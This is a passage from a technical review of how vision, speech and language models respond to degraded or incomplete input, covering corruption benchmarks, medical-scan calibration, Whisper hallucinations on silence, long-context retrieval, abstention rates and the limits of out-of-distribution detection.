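Blur turned right answers wrong most often. Overall, 23% of the right answers became wrong under corruption, but this is not an estimate for everyday use, because Sui and colleagues chose questions on which three small models had changed their answers when the image was corrupted.

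Corruption also turned about 10% of wrong answers into right ones, which the study attributes mostly to instability rather than better perception. Across all pairs of original and corrupted images, 12.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 7.2 points. A modest drop in accuracy can therefore hide a larger number of newly wrong answers.

### Repeated answers on medical scans

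*MedQ-Deg* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger test, covering 40 models, 24,894 question-answer pairs and 18 kinds of image damage. The images came from seven types of medical imaging, including CT, MRI, X-ray and ultrasound. Some kinds of damage were specific to one type of imaging, such as the streaks that appear when a CT scanner records too few angles.

Three radiologists helped set two severity levels for each kind of damage by marking points on a continuous range. The mild level left the features needed for a diagnosis intact, while the severe level made diagnosis difficult but feasible. The radiologists also reviewed the finished images and removed about 8% of the pairs, including those in which nothing diagnostic remained. An expert should therefore still be able to answer every question in the benchmark, and the results do not cover unreadable scans.

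To measure confidence, Liu and colleagues asked each question ten times, with settings that allow the answer to vary, and checked how well the ten answers agreed:

$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln K}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i$$

Here *K* is the number of options and $p_i$ is the share of the ten answers that chose option *i*. If all ten agree, *C* is 1. If there are four options and the answers split eight to two between two of them, *H* is 0.50 and *C* is 0.64. The method needs no access to the model's workings and does not depend on the model's ability to describe its own confidence, but it requires ten answers for every question.

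Calibration shift is average confidence minus accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that it was positive for every model and grew as the images got worse. They call this the "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect", after people's tendency to overestimate themselves at things they have little skill in. In one of their examples, a model found a liver lesion on a clean CT scan but missed it, with similarly high confidence, on a degraded copy where it was still visible.

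The growth in calibration shift is better evidence than the fact that the shift is positive. Agreement measures consistency, so a model that chose option A every time would have a confidence of 1 whatever its accuracy. But the shift can grow even when confidence falls. If accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.64 and confidence from 0.90 to 0.87, the shift grows from 0.20 to 0.23. This meets the researchers' definition of the effect, although confidence has fallen half as much as accuracy. The finding is therefore compatible with the partial response that Su and colleagues measured in image classifiers.

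The paper also describes the accuracy loss in stronger terms than its numbers support. It refers to a "cliff effect" and "catastrophic collapse" at the severe level of damage. Its own averages over both levels show a drop of 3.0 points when the questions are grouped by skill and 3.6 when they are grouped by kind of damage. Averaged over the 40 models, the results in its table show a loss of 1.2 points at the mild level and 5.8 at the severe one. The largest loss was 8.6 points, for Gemma-3 27B, which fell from 61.0% to 52.5%. GPT-5 fell from 70.3% to 64.3%. Three models did slightly better on mildly damaged images than on clean ones.

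The decline gets faster, with accuracy falling about four times as much from mild to severe as from clean to mild. However, the radiologists set the levels by clinical judgement, so the two steps may not be equally large, and three points are too few to locate a sudden drop. Sui and colleagues' results suggest that the net loss in accuracy may also understate how many right answers became wrong.

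Liu and colleagues checked their artificial damage by also testing the models on 2,000 questions about scans with real defects, and the models ranked in nearly the same order on both. The models, which include GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all date from 2025 or earlier.

### Newer models

In *BRUCE*, Rehman and Shafique (2026) tested seven models, including two more recent ones, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on chemistry and mathematics questions. They blurred, rotated and cropped the images and lowered their contrast, applying each change at four levels.

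On the easier chemistry set, this damage lowered average accuracy from 58.5% on clean images to 43.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, and from 58.0% to 53.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Two older open models did much better, and the stronger one, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, fell only from 87.2% to 84.2%.

The figures for Claude are hard to trust. On the harder chemistry set, Claude got none of the clean questions right, yet it averaged 13.6% when Rehman and Shafique cut away parts of the image from one side. On the easier set, it also did better on the cut images (68.7%) than on whole ones. The researchers got the same zero in repeated runs and do not settle on a cause. A problem in presenting the questions or reading the answers seems at least as likely as a weakness in Claude's vision.

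We can also learn little about confidence from these results. The study's main index combines accuracy loss with three other quantities. One is the change in calibration error, which the researchers included only for models that provided a confidence. Another, called "entropy", measures how evenly a model's chosen letters are spread across the whole test. A model that mostly picked B would have low entropy, however unsure it was about each question.

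In one case that bears on silent failure, the model had to compare the acid strengths of four molecules in a picture. It answered correctly with the whole image, and again after Rehman and Shafique had removed 20% and then 60% of it. With 80% removed, it answered incorrectly. Its written reasoning was still coherent but did not mention that most of the molecules' structure was missing. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to treat a fluent explanation as evidence that the image was good enough.

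### Which damage is silent

For every kind of image damage tested, at least one signal from at least one model gave some warning. Blur can leave stated confidence unchanged while internal confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones. The table sorts the results by type of damage and signal.

| Damage | Signal that responded | Signal that did not, or hardly did |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur and similar corruption, image classifier | Average softmax confidence, by about six points per ten points of accuracy (Su and colleagues) | None tested |
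| Motion blur, low resolution and moderate darkness, Qwen2-VL-2B | Internal confidence (Ferdous) | Stated confidence |
| Severe darkness with noise, Qwen2-VL-2B and SmolVLM | None reliably | Internal confidence in both; stated confidence in Qwen2-VL-2B |
| Heavy defocus blur, older commercial models | Refusals, mainly by GPT-4V (Borszukovszki and colleagues) | Stated confidence, which fell too little |
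| JPEG compression, older commercial models | None clearly | Stated confidence and refusals |
| Damage to medical scans, 40 models | None fully | Agreement between repeated answers, which did not keep pace with accuracy (Liu and colleagues) |

Severe darkness comes closest to causing errors without any warning from the model's confidence, but only in the small models. In the separate follow-up study, *Bigger or Cheaper?*, a larger model's internal confidence did provide a warning on dark photographs. JPEG compression produced almost no warning in the commercial models, although it also did limited harm on the easy questions.

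Stated confidence has been the least reliable of the signals, at least in the models for which researchers have published both stated confidence and accuracy. Internal confidence is a better signal, but developers can't always read it. We can't tell from the results for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash whether either signal has improved in newer models.

The type of damage also predicts the loss of accuracy poorly unless its severity is known. Changes in brightness, exposure and contrast lowered the medical models' accuracy by only 2.0 points, the least of five categories, while artifacts specific to medical imaging lowered it by 5.4. In Ferdous's test, however, darkness was the only damage that severely reduced accuracy. The radiologists had kept every scan bright enough for a diagnosis, whereas Ferdous cut the brightness to 15% and added noise.

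## Poor input to speech and language models

Noise, gaps and errors damage recordings and documents as well as photographs. Speech and language models usually return whole sentences instead of a class name, and a fluent sentence does not show which words came from the input and which the model filled in.

### What counts as poor sound or text

For a recording, input quality includes the strength of the speech relative to the background noise, which engineers express as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 20 dB the speech has 100 times the power of the noise, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Input quality also includes whether anyone is speaking, since even a clean recording may contain ten seconds without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty.

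Some damage to text is easy to see. "Metfromin", a typing error for the drug metformin, is not a word. But a scanner that misses a decimal point turns "1.5 mg" into "15 mg", which looks just as normal as the original. If a contract has lost a page, a sentence may break off halfway, or the gap may fall between two paragraphs and leave no trace. A language model usually accepts all of these texts, because its vocabulary includes tokens short enough to spell almost any string of characters.

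Text can also be intact and still not support an answer. An order might give two conflicting delivery dates, or a user might ask how much paint a room needs without giving its size. In a long document, the answer may be present but hard to find, as when one exclusion on page 140 of an insurance policy decides a claim.

### How a model fills a gap

A model that generates text computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, adds one token to the output, and repeats. The probability of a whole text *y* for an input *x* is the product of the steps:

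$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1}, x)$$

The model predicts each word from the input and the text so far. When the input gives little information about the next word, the prediction depends mostly on the text so far.

Suppose a doctor dictates "take one tablet once daily", and in similar sentences the word is "twice" 60% of the time and "once" 40%. On a clear recording, the sound might fit "once" 100 times better than "twice". Weighting each word's frequency by how well it fits the sound gives "once" a probability of 40/40.6, or 0.99. If a cough covers the word, both fit equally well, and "twice" becomes the more likely word, at 0.6. A network doesn't do this calculation explicitly, but training pushes its probabilities toward these values. The transcript then reads "take one tablet twice daily", with no sign of the cough.

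A reader can take the 0.6 as a warning only if they can see the token probabilities, and averaging those probabilities can hide it. If the other four words each have a probability of 0.98, the average is 0.90, even though the word that determines the dose has a probability of only 0.6.

Silence is also a problem. A model can produce an empty transcript only if the end-of-text token is the most probable token at the first step, and many speech models were trained on few examples in which it should be.

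### Words written over silence

Whisper is a speech recognition model that OpenAI released in 2022 and developers still use widely. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke et al. (2024) ran it on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a collection of recordings for research on aphasia, a language disorder that can cause long pauses in speech. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had spoken, according to the summary in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026). Of these invented passages, 38% were explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. The error rate was higher for speakers with longer pauses, so the errors affected people with a speech difficulty more.

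Zolkepli then tested Whisper on recordings with no speech. One set had 42 clips of quiet room noise, at six noise levels and seven lengths. The large-v3 version produced words for 26 of them (61.9%) and some output, even if only a full stop, for all 42. It also produced words for 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other sounds. These tests did not use Whisper's usual routine of retrying a suspicious transcript with more randomness, so Whisper might do better with that routine on.

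Other researchers have measured different rates for the same model. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański and colleagues, 2025) reports that Whisper produced text from 40.3% of inputs, a figure that *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) quotes. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 86.9% before mitigation. No single figure describes Whisper, because the rate varies with the length of the clip, and probably with the kind of sound and the software settings.

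Whisper does produce some warnings. For example, it estimates the probability that a clip contains no speech, and a developer can discard transcripts when this exceeds a threshold. But Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a common program for running models at scale, has no setting for this threshold or for several of Whisper's other safeguards. A company that switches to vLLM can therefore lose these safeguards even if it keeps the same model.

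The network's activations can also contain a sign of hallucination, even when the transcript gives no warning. Aparin and colleagues found that a linear rule can pick out hallucinations from the activations of the part of the network that processes sound. Adjusting those activations cut the hallucination rate from 86.9% to 27.3% but slightly reduced accuracy on real speech.

Training a speech model not to write text during silence can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that other developers had tuned on Malay speech and non-speech audio. It wrote much less text during silence, but it also missed many spoken phrases. He then tuned Whisper on silent clips and synthetic speech containing the phrases it most often invents, such as "thank you for watching", so the model had examples of both when to write those phrases and when not to.

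| Model | Silent clips with invented words | Spoken phrases recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 61.9% | 69.8% |
| Malay version, trained with added non-speech audio | 16.7% | 41.1% |
| Zolkepli's best version, trained with both | 2.4% | 82.7% |

Nothing in a transcript marks a missing phrase or an invented one, and a reader may find the missing phrase harder to notice. Zolkepli's best version improved on both measures, so the failure comes partly from training and is not inevitable in such models. That version still wrote words for 47.8% of real recordings without a voice. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) also reports cutting invented text on non-speech audio by more than 80%, with no loss of recognition accuracy.

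Newer speech models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper, tested four recent systems on recordings of noise alone, and they produced text for 25% to 36% of the files. The paper's own model, trained to estimate how uncertain the signal is, did so for 4.5%.

The choice of test recordings can almost completely hide how often a speech model invents text. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for two signs of invented text: long runs of repeated tokens, and words where a separate speech detector found no voice. At least one sign appeared in 54.7% of the clips from AudioSet, which consists of unedited YouTube sound, and in 0.41% of those from GigaSpeech, which also draws on YouTube but cuts its clips to the parts with speech.

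### Facts buried in long documents

Modarressi and colleagues built NoLiMa (2025) to test whether a language model can find a fact in a long text when the question shares no keywords with it. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the sentence "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" is hidden in irrelevant text, and the model is asked which character has been to Dresden. The text doesn't contain the word "Dresden", so the model has to connect the opera house with the city.

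*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports NoLiMa results for two small open models. A 4K length is about 4,000 tokens, or roughly 3,000 English words.

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7% | 32.9% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.6% | 19.4% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

Accuracy was already falling between 4K and 8K. Qwen3-4B lost half of its initial accuracy before 16K, and Qwen2.5-7B before 32K. Both models accept inputs of at least 64K, since the paper also tested them at that length on another question-answering task, so the length a model accepts is a poor guide to the length at which it works well. The decline also depends on the task. On the other question-answering task, Qwen2.5-7B fell only from 86.4% at 4K to 77.0% at 32K.

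The text contained the needed sentence at every length, so the model was limited by how it used the text. The paper's method, which uses the question to adjust how the model represents word positions, raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32K without adding any information.

Two inputs of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty, depending on what they contain. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the relevant passage in place and added irrelevant ones. Passages that a search system had selected as related to the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages, and the difference grew as more were added. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that length also has an effect of its own, with performance declining on longer inputs even when models retrieved the right evidence.

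The largest current models do far better on some long-context tests. The software developer Simon Willison reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% at 256K to 512K tokens and 96.3% at 512K to 1M on the company's test with eight hidden items. These scores rule out any general claim that language models fail beyond 32K tokens, but they do not show how well the model would do when the question and the passage share no keywords.

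Real documents remain harder. GDP.pdf, a test by the data company Surge AI, requires answers that combine evidence from text, tables, charts and footnotes in 100 documents totaling 4,592 pages. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models independently, found that GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting every criterion on 33.2% of the tasks. Under this strict scoring, a model with an independent 91% chance of meeting each of a task's 12 criteria would pass only about a third of such tasks. The test also combines several difficulties, so the result does not show how much length contributes to the failures.

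These scores don't show whether the models signalled that a document was too long for them, because NoLiMa grades only the answer. A wrong name counts the same whether or not the model expressed doubt. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses an adapted version of the test, with inputs of 10,000 to 1 million characters, in which models must also cite the sentences that support their answers. Users can then check the answer against the citation. If a model answers "Yuki" and cites a sentence about someone's breakfast, even a user who has not read the document can see the mismatch.

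### Questions that the input cannot answer

Suppose a user asks how long a pump takes to empty a 300-litre tank but leaves out the pump's rate. A model might assume 10 litres a minute and answer 30 minutes. The arithmetic is right, but unless the model states its assumption, the user can't tell from the answer that the question was incomplete. The useful response is to ask for the rate or to decline to answer, which researchers call abstention.

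*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 leading models of the time on 20 datasets, which included questions with too little information, false premises or no known answer. Larger models were little better than smaller ones at abstaining, or declining to answer. Reasoning fine-tuning, extra training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before answering, reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects that such training concentrates on.

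The way developers reward models may partly explain why models guess when the input is poor. Kang and colleagues' networks learned to abstain because training penalised wrong answers. If training rewards only correct answers and does not penalise wrong ones, it favours guessing, however poor the question is.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved, but fail to abstain when it can't. Similarly, Whisper's activations contained a signal missing from its transcripts. Both studies of abstention are from 2025, and developers have since released several generations of models.

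Missing facts and false premises are faults in a question's content, whereas scanning and typing errors change only the wording of a question that may originally have had a good answer. If "1.5 mg" has become "15 mg", a model can still answer a question about the dose from the text, and there is no obvious reason for it to decline. A model that abstains well on incomplete questions could therefore still miss this kind of error.

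### How often leading models guess

Artificial Analysis runs a test called AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

This definition comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. In effect, the rate measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the right answer. The table combines that page with two others from Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

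| Model | Effort | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |

A high guessing rate does not necessarily mean many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Carbon, at high effort, answered 58% of the questions correctly. Of the other 42 in 100, it answered about 5 wrongly. Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, answered 79% correctly and had a net score of 67. Artificial Analysis (2025) adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so Claude Fable 5.2 gave about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its guessing rate was therefore about 57%, but that rate applies only to the 21 in 100 questions it did not answer correctly.

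Such large differences between capable models suggest that declining depends heavily on how developers build and configure a model. Size does not explain the pattern, since the small model LFM3-1.7B had a rate of 8%. The rate can also change quickly between one company's models. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. The choice of questions can also affect the rate. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports a rate of 15% for that model on the earlier version and 4% on the current one, although GPT-6 Astra's rate hardly changed.

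These figures concern questions that reach the model intact but that it lacks the knowledge to answer. Damaged input can instead give a model a clear but false answer, as the misread dose does. A hospital therefore cannot use Gemini 4 Argon's 4% to estimate how often the model would catch a dose that a scanner had changed.

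## Why unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect

A developer can try to make up for a model's missing warnings by adding an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, a separate test that flags inputs unlike the training data. The detector computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. Nobody can collect every kind of unfamiliar input in advance, so developers usually have to choose the threshold from familiar data alone, for example so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs.

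Most detectors compute a score from the classifier's output or from its features, the activations in its last hidden layer. Others use a second model that estimates how probable each input is.

### Scores from the classifier's output

The standard baseline is softmax confidence, also called maximum softmax probability:

$$s_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \, p(y = k \mid x)$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that a network's confidence score is misleading if taken literally but often useful for ranking inputs. Their network for handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise. Its confidence on real digits was usually higher still, so the score separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.95 against photographs of scenes.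 The score did much worse when the unfamiliar data were similar to the training data. For a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, the AUROC against blog posts was only 0.61.

Softmax discards the overall level of the class scores, and the energy score, from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020), keeps it:

$$E(x) = -T \ln \sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Here $f_k(x)$ is the score for class *k*, and *T* is a temperature, often set to 1. Higher energy means the input is more likely to be unfamiliar. For the cat, dog and horse network, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give an energy of −2.4, while scores of −8, −9 and −10 give 7.6, although the softmax values are the same. The maximum logit, a simpler alternative, is the largest class score, here 2 or −8. A developer can compute the energy score on a finished classifier without retraining it, as *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation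 on plant diseases, notes.

Energy uses the same class scores as softmax, so it can't separate two inputs that produce the same scores. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested 14 image models on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and on three sets of unfamiliar images. They set each threshold to accept 95% of the ImageNet images. At these thresholds, on average, softmax confidence accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar images, and energy and maximum logit each accepted more than 60%.

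How much the energy score improved on softmax confidence depended on the kind of unfamiliar input. With ResNet-50, switching to energy reduced the share of texture photographs accepted from 66% to 59%. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes, the share accepted was about 78% with either score.

### Distance between features

A detector can instead measure how far an input's features lie from those of the training images. The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which gives the score

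$$s(x) = -\min_c \,(e(x) - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (e(x) - \mu_c)$$

where $e(x)$ is the list of features, $\mu_c$ is the average list for class *c*, and Σ records how much the features vary and how they vary together. A low score means that the input is far from every class.

Dividing by the usual variation gives more weight to differences in features that vary little among the training images. Suppose a network has two unrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25 within each class. An input that differs from the average cat by 2 in the first feature has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. If it differs by 2 in the second feature instead, the squared distance is 2²/0.25 = 16.

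Detecting unfamiliar inputs from a network's features works only if those features differ from the features of familiar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. They then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance could detect photographs of dogs as unfamiliar. It did so with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped almost entirely.

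### Two questions that miss the point

Li and colleagues argue that a better formula cannot fix either kind of detector, because neither measures whether an input came from a different distribution. Scores based on a classifier's output measure whether the label is uncertain, and distances measure whether the features are far from those seen in training, although both often correctly identify whether the distribution is different.

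A model can be uncertain about a familiar input or confident about an unfamiliar one. Many ImageNet photographs are familiar but show several objects, so more than one label could be right and the model is uncertain. Scores based on the classifier's output separated these photographs from the unfamiliar ones in ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The models were also often highly confident about photographs of striped textures, which match none of the ImageNet classes, and the scores did little better than chance at separating these from familiar images.

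Li and colleagues tested how much of the problem lies in the features. They took four networks trained on ImageNet and collected their features for familiar and unfamiliar images. For each network and each unfamiliar set, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, to tell the two kinds of image apart. The oracle learned from examples of the unfamiliar set, which no real detector would have. When tested on new images from the same sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate ImageNet from the harder unfamiliar sets.

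The paper treats the oracle's remaining error as irreducible for any detector that uses those features. That claim is slightly too strong, because a more flexible classifier might find a boundary that a linear one misses. But an ordinary detector has a much harder task than the oracle, since it is not trained on the unfamiliar images.

The experiment also revealed a second source of error, which is that only some of a network's hundreds or thousands of features help detect a particular kind of unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to the features of familiar and unfamiliar images together. They tried keeping 32, 64, 128 or 256 of these directions and chose the number that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. For the two vision transformers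 among the four networks, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle.

A developer could not make this choice without examples of the unfamiliar images, and no single choice works for all of them. The 32 directions selected for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of that set but made detection significantly worse for textures and for iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs. Detectors that combined features with class scores did better on textures for some models but had no consistent advantage on the other two sets.

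These detectors can still work in some cases, although the argument rules out a guarantee. Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline worked well on scenes and noise, and Su and colleagues found that confidence falls somewhat on corrupted pictures. A classifier may happen to learn features that reveal a particular kind of damage, but the training objective doesn't require it to, so the developer can't assume that it has.

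### Density models and the house numbers

A density model seems to measure directly how unfamiliar an image is. It learns from unlabelled training images and assigns each new image a density, which is meant to be high where training images are common and low where they are rare. A developer could then reject low-density images before they reach the classifier.

One type, the normalizing flow, converts an image *x* into a list of numbers *z* = *f*(*x*) through reversible steps. Training makes these lists follow a simple bell-shaped distribution. The density of the image is then

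$$\ln p(x) = \ln p_z(f(x)) + \ln \left| \det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x} \right|$$

where the last term corrects for how much *f* stretches or squeezes the space around the image.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained a flow called Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers (*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, 2018). They reported the densities in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's density, divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

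| Images given to a model trained on CIFAR-10 | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 3.46 |
| House numbers | 2.39 |
| Images of one constant colour | 0.59 |

The model was trained on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, but it assigned a higher density to images of house numbers. The gap averaged 1.07 bits per value. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, or a factor of about 2 to the power of 3,300 in density. A detector that rejected low-density images would therefore accept the house numbers more readily than CIFAR-10 test images.

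Nalisnick and colleagues found the same result with two other types of density model, and averaging five copies of Glow didn't remove it. When they trained a model on house numbers instead, it did not assign CIFAR-10 a higher density.

### Why simple images score higher

Nalisnick and colleagues traced the effect to the spread of pixel values. SVHN's house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. Suppose a model fits a bell curve to each pixel, centred on a mid-grey of 128. A pixel at 128 has the highest density, so a flat grey picture scores higher than every photograph in the training set. The paper's derivation is approximate and covers only a restricted kind of flow, but the researchers confirmed its prediction that moving the pixel values of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images closer to 128 would raise the density of both sets.

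Moving pixels toward mid-grey lowers the contrast, which reduces input quality. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) found a similar effect for blur in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Blurring an image increased its likelihood, and the images with the highest likelihoods looked like cartoons or blurry pictures, although the training data contained no cartoons. On a set of face photographs, likelihood had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image.

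A blurred or low-contrast image therefore tends to get a more normal density score than the original. Noise should usually have the opposite effect because it makes an image more complex. These results apply to densities of whole images, not to the densities of a few measured properties, such as sharpness, that a developer can use in an input check.

Researchers have offered several explanations, most of them compatible. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) reports that simple images consistently have the highest likelihoods, and corrects the score for each image's complexity. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* (2021) examines the hypothesis that small local patterns, which all kinds of images share, dominate the likelihood. A model that has learned how neighbouring pixels relate in pictures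 of trucks can use this to predict the pixels in a picture of a house number, and a smooth wall is even easier to predict.

Glow assigns house numbers a high density, yet none of the images it generates look like house numbers. This happens because density is not the same as probability. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but nobody will ever see it, because there are vastly more sequences with about 600 heads.

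*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to images. The probability of a region is roughly its density multiplied by its volume. If a model puts 0.1% of its probability into a region with one ten-thousandth of the main region's volume, the density there is about ten times as high, but only one in a thousand generated images comes from it. Simple images can occupy such small regions because they vary in fewer ways.

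To repair density-based detection, Kamkari and colleagues also estimate the number of directions in which images can vary around a given input, called the local intrinsic dimension. Their detector accepts an input only if both its density and its local dimension are high. It matched or exceeded the best published results among detectors that use the same density models.

The bias toward simple images is very general. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by the density that several kinds of network assigned them. The rankings from a diffusion model and from PixelCNN++, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.89. The PixelCNN++ ranking also had a correlation of 0.90 with a ranking by how well each image compressed as a JPEG.

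Lu and colleagues then trained Glow on a single image, the one with the lowest density in the training set. It still ranked the test images in much the same order as the fully trained version, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two points in training. The bias toward simple images therefore can't come only from simple images in the training data. They do not claim to know its cause. They also found that the ranking still ran from simple to complex after a correction for JPEG size, so such a correction can improve detection without removing the bias.

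### Even a perfect density can give the wrong ranking

Li and colleagues object to density models on more basic grounds. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input is unfamiliar increases with the ratio

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{unfamiliar})}{p(x \mid \text{familiar})}$$

A density model estimates only how common an input is among familiar data, which is the denominator of the ratio. A developer can't work out the ratio without also knowing how common the input is among unfamiliar data.

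They illustrate this with single numbers instead of images. Familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model of the familiar values gives −2 and 2 the same density, although 2 is far more likely than −2 to be unfamiliar. Its AUROC is 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its curve centred far to the left, assigns lower densities to larger values and reaches the best possible AUROC of 0.92. But a developer would choose that model only after learning that the unfamiliar values lie to the right.

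The same conflict appeared with real features. Li and colleagues fitted a density model to the features of a ResNet-50, and each time they made it describe the familiar data less accurately, detection improved.

### When detection can be learned at all

Some of these limits do not depend on the method. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), studied what any algorithm can achieve when trained only on familiar data. They call detection learnable for a set of possible situations if one algorithm's average error approaches the best achievable as the training data grow, whichever situation in the set is the real one. They proved that detection is not learnable for the set of all situations.

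Unfamiliar inputs are hard to detect partly because they can look the same as familiar ones. Suppose that 10% of familiar pictures and 50% of unfamiliar ones have the same murky appearance, so the detector must either accept or reject all murky pictures. If 1% of incoming pictures are unfamiliar, rejecting the murky ones wrongly discards 9.9% of all pictures, while accepting them wrongly lets through only 0.5%. If half of the incoming pictures are unfamiliar, rejecting the murky ones wrongly discards 5% of all pictures, while accepting them wrongly lets through 25%. The better choice depends on how common unfamiliar pictures are, even though the training data are identical in both cases.

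Even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, detection can be impossible to learn. Fang and colleagues proved this under certain conditions on the detector, and Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved a stronger version without those conditions. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and infinitely many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar distributions fit the same examples. A gap could belong to the familiar data in one pair and to the unfamiliar data in another.

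Garov and Chaudhuri also found cases where detection is learnable. If every unfamiliar input is more than a known distance from every possible familiar one, a detector can safely accept anything within that distance of a training example. With enough examples, the accepted area covers nearly all familiar inputs. If the familiar inputs also lie within a limited range, the number of examples needed can be calculated in advance. Detection is also learnable if familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap and one of the two groups has a sufficiently smooth density.

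These results help explain why detectors do well at telling house numbers from animals in some tests but poorly at telling new animals from known ones. They are less encouraging for input quality, because blur and darkness increase gradually. The training set may include a slightly blurred picture but not a slightly worse one, with no gap between the two. Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. Their extended paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility results for AUROC, so having to choose a threshold is not the only cause of the problem.

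### Training with examples of unfamiliar input

The impossibility results assume that the algorithm trains only on familiar data. Outlier exposure drops that assumption by adding a second set of images, the outliers, and training the network to be uncertain about them:

$$L = L_{\text{familiar}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{outliers}}$$

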